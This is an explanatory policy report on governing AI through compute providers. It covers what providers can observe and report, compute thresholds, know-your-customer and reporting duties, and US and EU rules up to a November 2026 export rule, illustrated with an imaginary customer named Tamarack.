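# Standard Oversight Interfaces for National AI Compute Providers

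## What is oversight through compute, and what is an oversight interface?

Oversight through compute is an approach to AI regulation in which a government tracks the development of powerful AI systems through the organizations that supply their computing power, or "compute". Developers use compute to train a system (build it from data) and to run it afterwards. A compute provider is a company or public body that supplies large amounts of compute to outside customers or to its own AI developers. In most versions of this approach, the provider identifies its largest customers, records their usage, and reports very large uses to an authority. This gives the authority information beyond what developers themselves report.

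All this requires an authority with the power to question the provider and a practical way of doing so. A handful of American companies still run most of the world's cloud computing, but more and more countries want clouds governed by their own laws. Telephone operators faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when laws and technical standards gave them common interfaces for handing over intercepted calls. This raises the question of whether AI regulators could use a similar arrangement.

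### Why AI developers rent their chips

Training a large model means doing simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, an enormous number of times. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use specialised AI chips that perform many operations in parallel. A leading project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The chips have to work as one machine. Training goes best when they can exchange data over very fast connections, and it can falter when hardware breaks down, as the journalists Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported. This is why thousands of chips are housed together in a data centre, where they share a power supply and a cooling system.

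Few developers can pay for one. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of comparison, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. Ten thousand at that price come to $340 million, before anyone has bought land or a grid connection. At the top of the range, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of a single site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at $32 billion. So most developers rent, usually through infrastructure as a service (IaaS): the provider rents out raw computing capacity over a network, and the customer runs its own software on it. (Somebody who types questions into a chatbot is also using a distant data centre, but is buying a finished service and has no control over what the chips do.)

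Even the largest AI laboratories rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and both companies owned very little of that hardware. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

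*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should treat compute providers as intermediaries, much as they already treat banks. AI companies now largely report on themselves, and they have growing incentives to obscure the results. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can find and count them, and a provider can cut off a customer's access to them. One provider typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator has few firms to deal with, far fewer than there are banks. Only very large users are of interest, and the size of the bill is enough to rule out nearly everyone else, such as a university group with eight chips. Providers also already hold much of the useful information because they need it for billing, though how much it reveals is a separate technical question.

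The argument is weakest when the provider and developer are the same company. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use their parent companies' chips. Heim and colleagues would put such companies under the same duties, so that none could avoid them by labelling its compute use "internal". That formally closes the loophole, but these companies would still be reporting on themselves.

National borders are the other difficulty. A sovereign cloud puts data and operations under one state's law, and often under the control of that state's own firms and staff. States do not share a definition, as Whyman notes in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* (2025), and arrangements range from local data centres to majority local ownership. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 covers most of that range. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development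 Act in Depth* (2026), the Act's lowest level requires providers to keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU, while its highest excludes providers under foreign control and requires effective control over all software components.

### Four duties and one customer

"Monitoring compute" can mean any of four duties: identifying customers, keeping records, reporting events above a threshold, or watching activity as it happens. These differ considerably in what they require of the provider and how much the government learns. Suppose an imaginary company, Tamarack, rents 10,000 H100s for ninety days.

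A know-your-customer (KYC) duty, an idea from banking, requires a provider to establish who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before and while serving it. Suppose Tamarack is an Irish company whose Singapore parent belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. A provider that checked only the Irish registration would miss the Shenzhen headquarters, which matters most under a US export rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule applies based on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The export-control agency BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round limits on chip exports by using data centres in third countries. Even a provider that fully meets its KYC duty may not know what Tamarack is computing.

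Record keeping supports investigations after the fact. The provider keeps the contract, the payments, the dates and the quantity used (21.6 million chip-hours for Tamarack) for a period set by law. The government may never see these records. If a model that Tamarack trained later causes serious harm, investigators can obtain a warrant and trace the model to the company behind it. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases oversight should go no further than record keeping, with providers handing over information only under existing legal powers.

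Under a reporting duty, the provider must send a notice without waiting for a request. The usual trigger is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers measure that amount in two different ways, which give different results in Tamarack's case.

One way is to count all the operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer has the duty to notify, not the compute provider. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If Tamarack gets 40% of that in practice, its 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ after about 29 days.

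The other way is to count the capacity that a customer has at its disposal, whatever it does with it. The US rule of November 2026 uses total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 manages about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit, and some 760 H100s are enough to pass it. Tamarack's 10,000 exceed it thirteen times over on the first day. (Passing this threshold brings a licence requirement for the chips and not a report, but the arithmetic would be the same for either.)

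A count of total operations doesn't show how they were divided among models. Over ninety days Tamarack's chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company uses them all to train one model, that model uses about three times the European figure. If it divides them equally among four models, none reaches that figure, but the provider's bill is the same.

To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to look at what the chips are doing. In monitoring, the provider watches activity as it happens and compares it with what the customer has declared. For example, Tamarack may have declared four small models while the provider sees all 10,000 chips working for weeks on a single job. Heim and colleagues place such checks under "verification" and suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, while riskier ones may call for continuous monitoring. Monitoring is the most intrusive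 of the four duties and the least certain technically. Cutting Tamarack off would be a further step, which Heim and colleagues call enforcement and keep separate, since an authority may have reasons to act that did not come from the provider.

Actual rules combine these duties differently. *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a January 2024 proposal that would have required IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and report when foreign persons trained certain large models. A US rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) makes it a licence condition that the recipient run KYC checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. An objection to one duty need not apply to another, so someone who thinks live monitoring is an intolerable intrusion into trade secrets can still support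 KYC. Most of the privacy argument is about how far along this range a government should go.

### The interface and its layers

An oversight interface is a fixed technical and administrative channel through which a provider passes specified information to an authority. An official may learn a lot by phoning a data-centre manager she knows, but without a fixed channel, her successor cannot repeat the call and no auditor can check it afterwards. An interface has three layers, and two countries can agree on one while disagreeing about the others.

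The law that permits a request is at the bottom. It determines which authority may request information about Tamarack, what information it may request, on what grounds, and whether a judge must approve the request first. It also determines whether a provider in one country may answer an authority in another.

The procedure for making a request builds on the law. Someone at the authority has to sign the request and send it to a named office at the provider. The provider needs a way to confirm that the request is genuine, because even a good statute offers little protection if staff cannot tell a real request from a forged one. The provider also needs a deadline, a means of objecting, and a log that an inspector can read later.

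The technical format of the answer is the layer that determines whether an official can combine reports from different providers. If one provider described Tamarack's use in chip-hours, another in operations, and a third in megawatt-hours, an official could not add them up. Even "10,000 chips" is ambiguous, because chips differ in performance. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, by the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so 10,000 TPUv7s are equivalent to about 23,000 H100s. A shared format has to specify the unit, the conversion method, and a way of identifying customers, so that an official can tell that "Tamarack Ltd" in one file and its Singapore parent in another are the same business.

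The need for a common format is clearest when a customer uses several providers. Tamarack could rent 5,000 chips in one country and 5,000 in another and train a separate model at each site, or parts of the same one. Each provider would see half of the activity, and each half might fall below a threshold that the whole exceeds. Heim and colleagues regard standard, aggregated reporting across providers as crucial for this reason. Aggregation across borders also needs the legal layer, because somebody must have the right to receive both halves. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty, meaning formal control over AI assets, and operational sovereignty, which depends on being able to see and steer the machines. An authority can easily have the first without the second if it has a clear statutory right to Tamarack's records but no working channel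 for getting them.

### The comparison with telephone interception

In lawful interception, a network operator copies a named person's communications or call records for an authority that has legal permission. The authority presents its order, and the operator finds the line or account, copies the traffic, and delivers the copy at a handover interface, the standardised point where intercepted material passes from the company to the state. From the 1990s, many countries required operators to build this ability into their networks, and standards bodies wrote common specifications for it.

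People compare compute oversight with telephone interception because in both cases private companies run the infrastructure and hold information that the state wants. The companies and their equipment suppliers also work in many countries, each with its own rules about who may ask for what. Telephone operators ended up with shared technical formats while national laws stayed different, which is roughly what a common interface for compute would need. The parallel is loose in places. Heim and colleagues cite telecommunications law as a precedent, but they mean the duty to retain customer records rather than wiretapping. An interception order gives access to one person's conversations, while most proposals for compute concern the usage figures of a small number of companies. The comparison is closer on security and misuse, because an intruder could break into any standing channel into a provider's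 systems, or an official could misuse it, and decades of experience with telephone networks show how that happens.

There are already signs of conflict between sovereignty and oversight. The second level of the EU's proposal would have foreign-controlled providers take measures to avoid exposure to other countries' trade-control regimes, according to Inside Global Tech, and the US rule that depends on Tamarack's ultimate parent is part of such a regime. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that their scheme depended on adoption by many countries, since AI developers could otherwise move to places with laxer oversight. But many of the new clouds may be too small to train a leading model, and a state that controls its own cloud might watch it more closely than any foreign regulator could. It is therefore unclear whether fragmentation weakens oversight through compute and, if it does, whether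 a common interface would restore it at an acceptable risk.

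## What can a compute provider see and report?

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, gave the first full account of what a compute provider could do for a regulator. It built on a narrower 2023 proposal by two of them for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The paper describes four roles for a provider: a securer protects customers' models and data from theft, a record keeper stores information about who used how much compute, a verifier checks what customers declare, and an enforcer restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules. Its case study was a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025, but the technical analysis hardly depends on that order.

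Heim and colleagues drew on six interviews with commercial providers and on providers' privacy policies to assess what a provider could do for each capacity with its existing tools. The answers depend mostly on how much the provider must know about the customer's software. Keeping records and closing an account require no such knowledge, and Heim and colleagues call both highly feasible. Providers can probably also recognise a large training run or estimate its size, using technical readings from the machines. Checking what data a customer trained on, or blocking one model while the rest of the account keeps running, would require looking at the customer's code and data. Providers promise not to do that except in narrow circumstances, so Heim and colleagues judged both tasks impossible as things stood in 2024. They expect ordinary security measures such as locks, firewalls and up-to-date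 firmware to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

### Records and identities

Billing records are the strongest evidence a provider has. Providers charge by the type and number of chips and the time used, sometimes to the second, and Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter these figures. Providers also log power consumption and network traffic between machines, because they need both to keep a data centre running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware and put billing records in the top category, "currently deployable". The main limitation of billing records is that they don't cover companies that run their own data centres.

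A provider knows its customers' identities less reliably than their chip-hours, since customers supply their own names, addresses and payment cards and may give false ones. Heim and colleagues still consider identity checks likely to be feasible, because so few customers rent enough compute to matter that a provider can check each one thoroughly. They cite the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. Ansari is a little more cautious and rates KYC as "near-term" because, although any single provider could run the checks today, a customer whom one provider turns away can try another.

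### What kind of work the chips are doing

A legal threshold for training only works if someone can distinguish training from other uses of AI chips, such as scientific simulation and inference (running a finished model). Heim and colleagues call this workload classification. The crudest method relies only on the customer's order, since a customer that requests tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably wants to train something large. A finer method relies on measurements of the machines' activity. In a big training run, the chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little traffic goes to or from the internet.

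Software can learn such patterns from labelled examples. The best result available to Heim and colleagues was 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. They doubted it would carry over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the authorities.

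Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since achieved better results with less data. They sampled nine metrics every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Nvidia chips report these metrics without slowing down, and the metrics reveal nothing about the customer's code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It identified 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other runs as training.

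Those figures are good enough to justify questioning a customer, but hardly an accusation. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large workloads, of which 20 are training runs. At the same error rates, it would find nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 of the other 980, so three in five flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues proposed a procedure that tolerates more error, in which the classifier only checks the customer's own declaration, and staff follow up when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. The experiments also used no more than eight chips at a time, while a leading project uses tens of thousands.

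Classification is less reliable when customers try to disguise their workloads, and Rahman and Tajdari report accuracy of only 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. Ansari had rated the technique as deployable where customers cooperate and as needing more work where they don't, which still looks right. No single measurement can classify a workload conclusively. Developers train large models with short numbers as well as the longer, more precise ones that some people hoped would identify training, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that number format is unlikely to separate training from inference reliably.

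### Counting the operations

Estimating the size of a workload, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, comes down to one multiplication:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that peak, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting level in the revoked US order, therefore needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds on such chips. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. A provider would work backwards, using the chip-time it billed to estimate the number of operations.

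| Input | In the example | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 29,000 | Billing records |
| Time | 100 days | Billing records |
| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ operations a second | The chip's specification, if the provider knows the number format |
| Share of peak achieved | 40% | An assumption, or readings from the chips |
| Share of the total that went into one model | All of it | The customer's declaration, or workload classification |

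The fourth input is the hardest to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% may be too high. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) that training on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, when 35% to 50% counts as healthy. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for the first, longest stage of training and only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. A provider that knew only that it had billed 2.9 million chip-days would therefore have to allow for a total anywhere from about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations (at 5%) to 1.25 × 10²⁶ (at 50%). That range covers almost the whole distance between the EU's threshold and the old American one.

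Measurements from the chips narrow the estimate of a job's total computation a good deal. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia multiply the fraction of the time that a chip's matrix-multiplication units are busy by its clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. If the units are busy half the time and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, the chip is achieving 45% of its peak. This method requires no changes to the customer's software. Across 608 real training jobs, the results correlated fairly well with the utilisation that the jobs' own software reported (r = 0.78), and some of the disagreement came from errors in the software's figures. One job on 288 chips reported 54% when the chips were achieving 26%, because the software's formula did not suit a new type of model. In such a case the provider's figure would be more accurate than the developer's. Providers can also estimate the total from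 power draw, memory traffic and traffic between chips; the forum post *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* gives a median error of 10.4% for this method.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so a provider can't get it from the data sheet alone. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, and the method used at Nvidia gives a share of the peak for whichever format is running. A provider that guesses the format wrong could be out by a factor of two. A similar gap appears in an example from Heim and colleagues, who estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s 90 days at 34% of peak. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. They presumably assumed a lower peak speed, but their footnote doesn't state one.

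Developers have a second method that needs no hardware data. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data), and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, the result is about 10²⁶. Providers normally don't know the parameter or token count. Erben and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the thresholds in use are ten times apart. The researchers suggest that developers report both figures, with the hardware-based one as a ceiling because it usually includes everything the chips did.

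The provider's total is only an upper limit, however, and may be far above the compute used for any one model. Developers also use compute for experiments and abandoned versions. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) found that final training runs account for less than half of companies' R&D compute spending. The last line of the table is therefore rarely "all of it", and without the customer's help a provider can only say that no single model used more than a certain amount of compute.

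### Proving what is inside a workload

None of these techniques shows a provider the customer's code or data. A provider might estimate that a run took 10²⁶ operations without knowing whether the customer trained on genetic sequences or carried out a required safety test. Heim and colleagues reject letting providers inspect the code and data. They instead suggest confidential computing, a technology cloud companies already sell to customers who don't want their provider to be able to read their data.

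Normally, whoever operates a server can read its memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the hardware encrypts with keys that the operator never holds. It also offers attestation, in which the hardware computes a fingerprint of a program when it starts in the sealed area and signs that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can check the fingerprint and signature before trusting the machine. For Nvidia's chips, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, the signed report confirms that the chip is genuine and identifies its firmware and driver. The report alone gives no information about training, but further checks could build on it.

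Tamarack, the imaginary company with 10,000 rented chips, could use it to show that it had trained four small models instead of one large one. Tamarack and the regulator would first agree on a measuring program that both can inspect. Tamarack would run this program alongside its training code in the sealed area, and the program would output only four totals. The regulator would check that the fingerprint belonged to the agreed program and that the signature was valid. It would then know the totals without seeing the models or the data, or having to take anyone's word for them. The provider's bill would still be useful because the proof covers only work inside the sealed area. If the totals fell far short of the bill, the gap would need explaining. A customer might use the same method to prove that a model had passed a certain test, or that a certain dataset had or hadn't been used to train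 it.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated such proofs in production, and that researchers had explored proofs about training less than proofs about finished models. The hardware has improved since. Large models need many chips, so the links between chips need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt both those links and the memory. The slowdown seems small, at least for inference. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

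According to the same survey, designers achieved this speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attack, so customers still depend on the company that houses the machines. This may be acceptable to a customer that only wants privacy from a reputable cloud firm. It is a more serious gap for a regulator when the provider and the developer are the same company, because the company whose claims need checking then also has physical control of the chips.

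### Is training compute still the right thing to count?

This accounting assumes that the number of training operations is a fair guide to what a model can do. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90% to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which policy writers at Google DeepMind co-wrote. More pre-training reliably meant a more capable model. Developers have since found ways to improve a model with less compute. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning, scored 77% on a test of advanced science questions on which GPT-4o scored 48%, and Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Extra training on that scale would barely change a count of operations. The count may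 also miss distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, because it usually leaves out the larger model's training.

The objection is strongest for inference. Reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer, which uses compute that training thresholds don't count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute would be well below the European threshold, even though it performed like a model well above it.

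Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this against benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, during a fellowship at an institute that advocates such thresholds. Matching a tenfold increase in training took about 25 times as much inference. (The token counts given for one science benchmark, 1.6 million against 111,300, come to only 14 times.) A factor of 25 is almost exactly what Ord's rule implies, but the two differ on how far inference can replace training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the gains from extra inference always level off, and models with more training score higher at any given amount of inference, so a small model can't reach the top scores through extra inference alone. Ord had acknowledged these plateaus but expected developers to push them back. On most of the benchmarks they have moved, which weakens the thresholds, though the thresholds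 have not yet failed.

Ord's other worry is harder to answer. A developer could let a model reason at great length, train a new model of similar size on the best results, and repeat the cycle. Most of the compute might go into producing the data, leaving each final training run modest. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe such a loop directly but found the conditions for it in place, with the cost of running a standard set of tests falling about 73-fold a year. Expense is little safeguard, since the cost of reaching any given level of capability generally falls fast, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) argues in reply to a later essay by Ord. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly address the problem by counting the generation of synthetic data towards a model's total compute, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory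 guidelines* reports.

Most defenders of training compute thresholds now present them as a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. They argue that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. Epoch AI takes this view, as does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute treats it as one possible trigger among several. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) also accepts thresholds as a first screen but considers them insufficient without some oversight of inference.

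Proposals to repair the thresholds would require more from providers. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would blur a clear line. A provider could hardly apply this threshold from outside, because it would have to know what the later stages of training were for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud companies track when a model's inference compute exceeds its training compute, but acknowledges that this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs. A popular chatbot might exceed that threshold simply by having many users. Ansari adds that KYC checks would have to handle huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long contracts, and that monitoring individual queries, unlike monitoring a training run, affects ordinary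 users' privacy.

The US rule of November 2026 counts the capacity available to a customer. This method avoids much of this dispute, because chips count equally whether they train models or run them. To apply it, a provider needs little more than its billing records and the chips' specifications. But it treats the operator of a harmless chatbot and the developer of a dangerous model alike if they rent the same number of chips.

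## What duties do governments place on compute providers today?

Most of compute providers' current duties come from laws that had little to do with monitoring AI development. The American duties began as a measure against hackers and later became a way to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, while the European ones mainly concern cybersecurity and energy. An American proposal from January 2024 came closest to the kind of oversight that Heim and colleagues describe, but it never took effect.

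### The American plan to identify foreign customers

President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two requirements in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

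Under the proposal, each provider would write and follow a customer identification programme. It would collect the name and address of Tamarack, the imaginary Irish company, along with its source of payment, email address, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which it managed its account. Because Tamarack is foreign, the provider would also have to verify its identity. (American customers would supply the same details, but the provider wouldn't normally have to check them.) The same requirements would apply to every "beneficial owner", meaning an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Providers could choose their own methods if these gave them a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify each year that the programme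 was up to date. The certificate would include how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

Foreign resellers, which rent capacity from an American provider and rent it out again, would have to run programmes of their own. A provider with evidence that a reseller was not running one would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Several companies had asked for this, arguing that the 2021 order did not cover those subsidiaries. Tamarack could therefore have avoided the checks by renting from an American provider's Irish subsidiary that ran its own data centre in Dublin.

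The deadline for reporting training was 15 days after the transaction or after the provider learned of it. The report would identify the customer, its ultimate owner and its method of payment. It would also give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the chip model, and how the customer protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would list any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years. A provider has the dates and the chip model in its contract. But its estimate of the operations could easily be several times too high or too low, and it could hardly learn about past thefts of weights except by asking the customer.

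The proposal contained no compute threshold. Commerce would define the covered models through separate rules, which it could update as the technology changed. The proposal gave several examples of how the duty would apply. An American company that invested in a foreign one partly by giving it cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the credits would pay for training such a model. If a project started small and outgrew its specifications, the duty would begin at that point. If a company trained a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building, the company would have to report, rather than the building's owner.

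Industry objected to the identity checks before the plan covered AI. Commerce asked for views on the checks in 2021 and received 21 comments. Many commenters supported record keeping, but some doubted that the checks would catch anyone, since capable hackers know how to avoid them. Others expected substantial costs, asked how the rule would fit with European privacy law, or warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

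The doubt about effectiveness is more convincing for hackers than for AI developers. A hacker needs a few servers for a few days, whereas nobody can rent 10,000 H100s for three months without a long negotiation. But the proposal didn't distinguish between them. It covered every IaaS account, including free trials, along with services such as content delivery networks, so providers would have checked many small customers for each one that mattered to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the yearly cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. It had no figures on how many telecom resellers also resell cloud capacity, so its estimate of the number of affected firms ranged from 25 to 1,837. A rule that applied only above a compute threshold would have avoided most of this uncertainty. The warning that customers would move abroad is, if anything, more convincing now that more countries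 are building their own clouds.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce never issued a final rule. The revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the mandate for training reports but left Order 13984 in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirements without the training reports.

### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

A year after that proposal, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the chips themselves, a much broader approach. The AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. It also put a new control on the weights of certain advanced models.

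Some countries would have received a quota of chip performance, measured in TPP. For data centres, chips that a company received under an ordinary licence would have counted against its host country's quota, but a company with a special authorisation would have had its own quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient would have been exempt, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

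The control on weights also affected cloud companies. If a customer trained a controlled model and then sent it abroad, the provider might in some cases have aided and abetted a violation. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), providers were to ask customers training such models whether they intended to export them, and to apply for a licence if one was needed.

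Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until a November 2026 rule formally removed it. Morrison Foerster describes lasting confusion about which parts still applied during that time.

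### The rule of November 2026

Until that month, American export law required a licence to send an advanced chip to a Chinese company, but let the company rent the same chip in Malaysia without one. BIS had concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

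The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that position. It still controls the movement of chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of compute, which the rule calls "significant", to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group consists of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

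Officials will consider each licence application on its merits. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social network shows its users. Data centres that were already serving customers for whom the rule requires a licence have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

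The details may still change because this is an "interim final" rule, which takes effect first and is opened for comment afterwards. Comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

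A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt on condition of regular reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Few other parts of current law give an authority information about large amounts of compute on a fixed schedule. The reports cover chip shipments but not how the chips are used.

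### How many chips make 12 million?

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length, so Nvidia's published 8-bit speed for the H100 gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, so the result is almost the same (989 × 16 = 15,824). The formula includes the bit length so that officials don't have to ask which number format a customer uses, a question that makes counting operations awkward.

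Passing the threshold therefore takes 758 H100s, which would fill 95 of the usual eight-chip servers and cost about $26 million at the H100's release price. The older the chips, the more of a data centre they take up before reaching the threshold.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
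| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

(These speeds leave out the doubled figures that Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers.)

The threshold is low by the standards of leading AI projects. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 380 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. So the rule covers many customers who could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time but could run one that someone else had trained. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists both training and running such models among its concerns.

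Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning that their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose Tamarack rents 500 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide 15.8 million. The operator needs a licence if the sites are linked, but may not need one if they only belong to the same company. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to work out whether theirs might count as one, and expect the aggregation method to be a main subject of comment.

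### How an export rule reaches a customer's owners

This rule about shipping chips also makes foreign data centres investigate who owns their customers. Suppose Tamarack wants to rent its 10,000 H100s from a Malaysian company, which buys its servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The manufacturer needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve a company like Tamarack, whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

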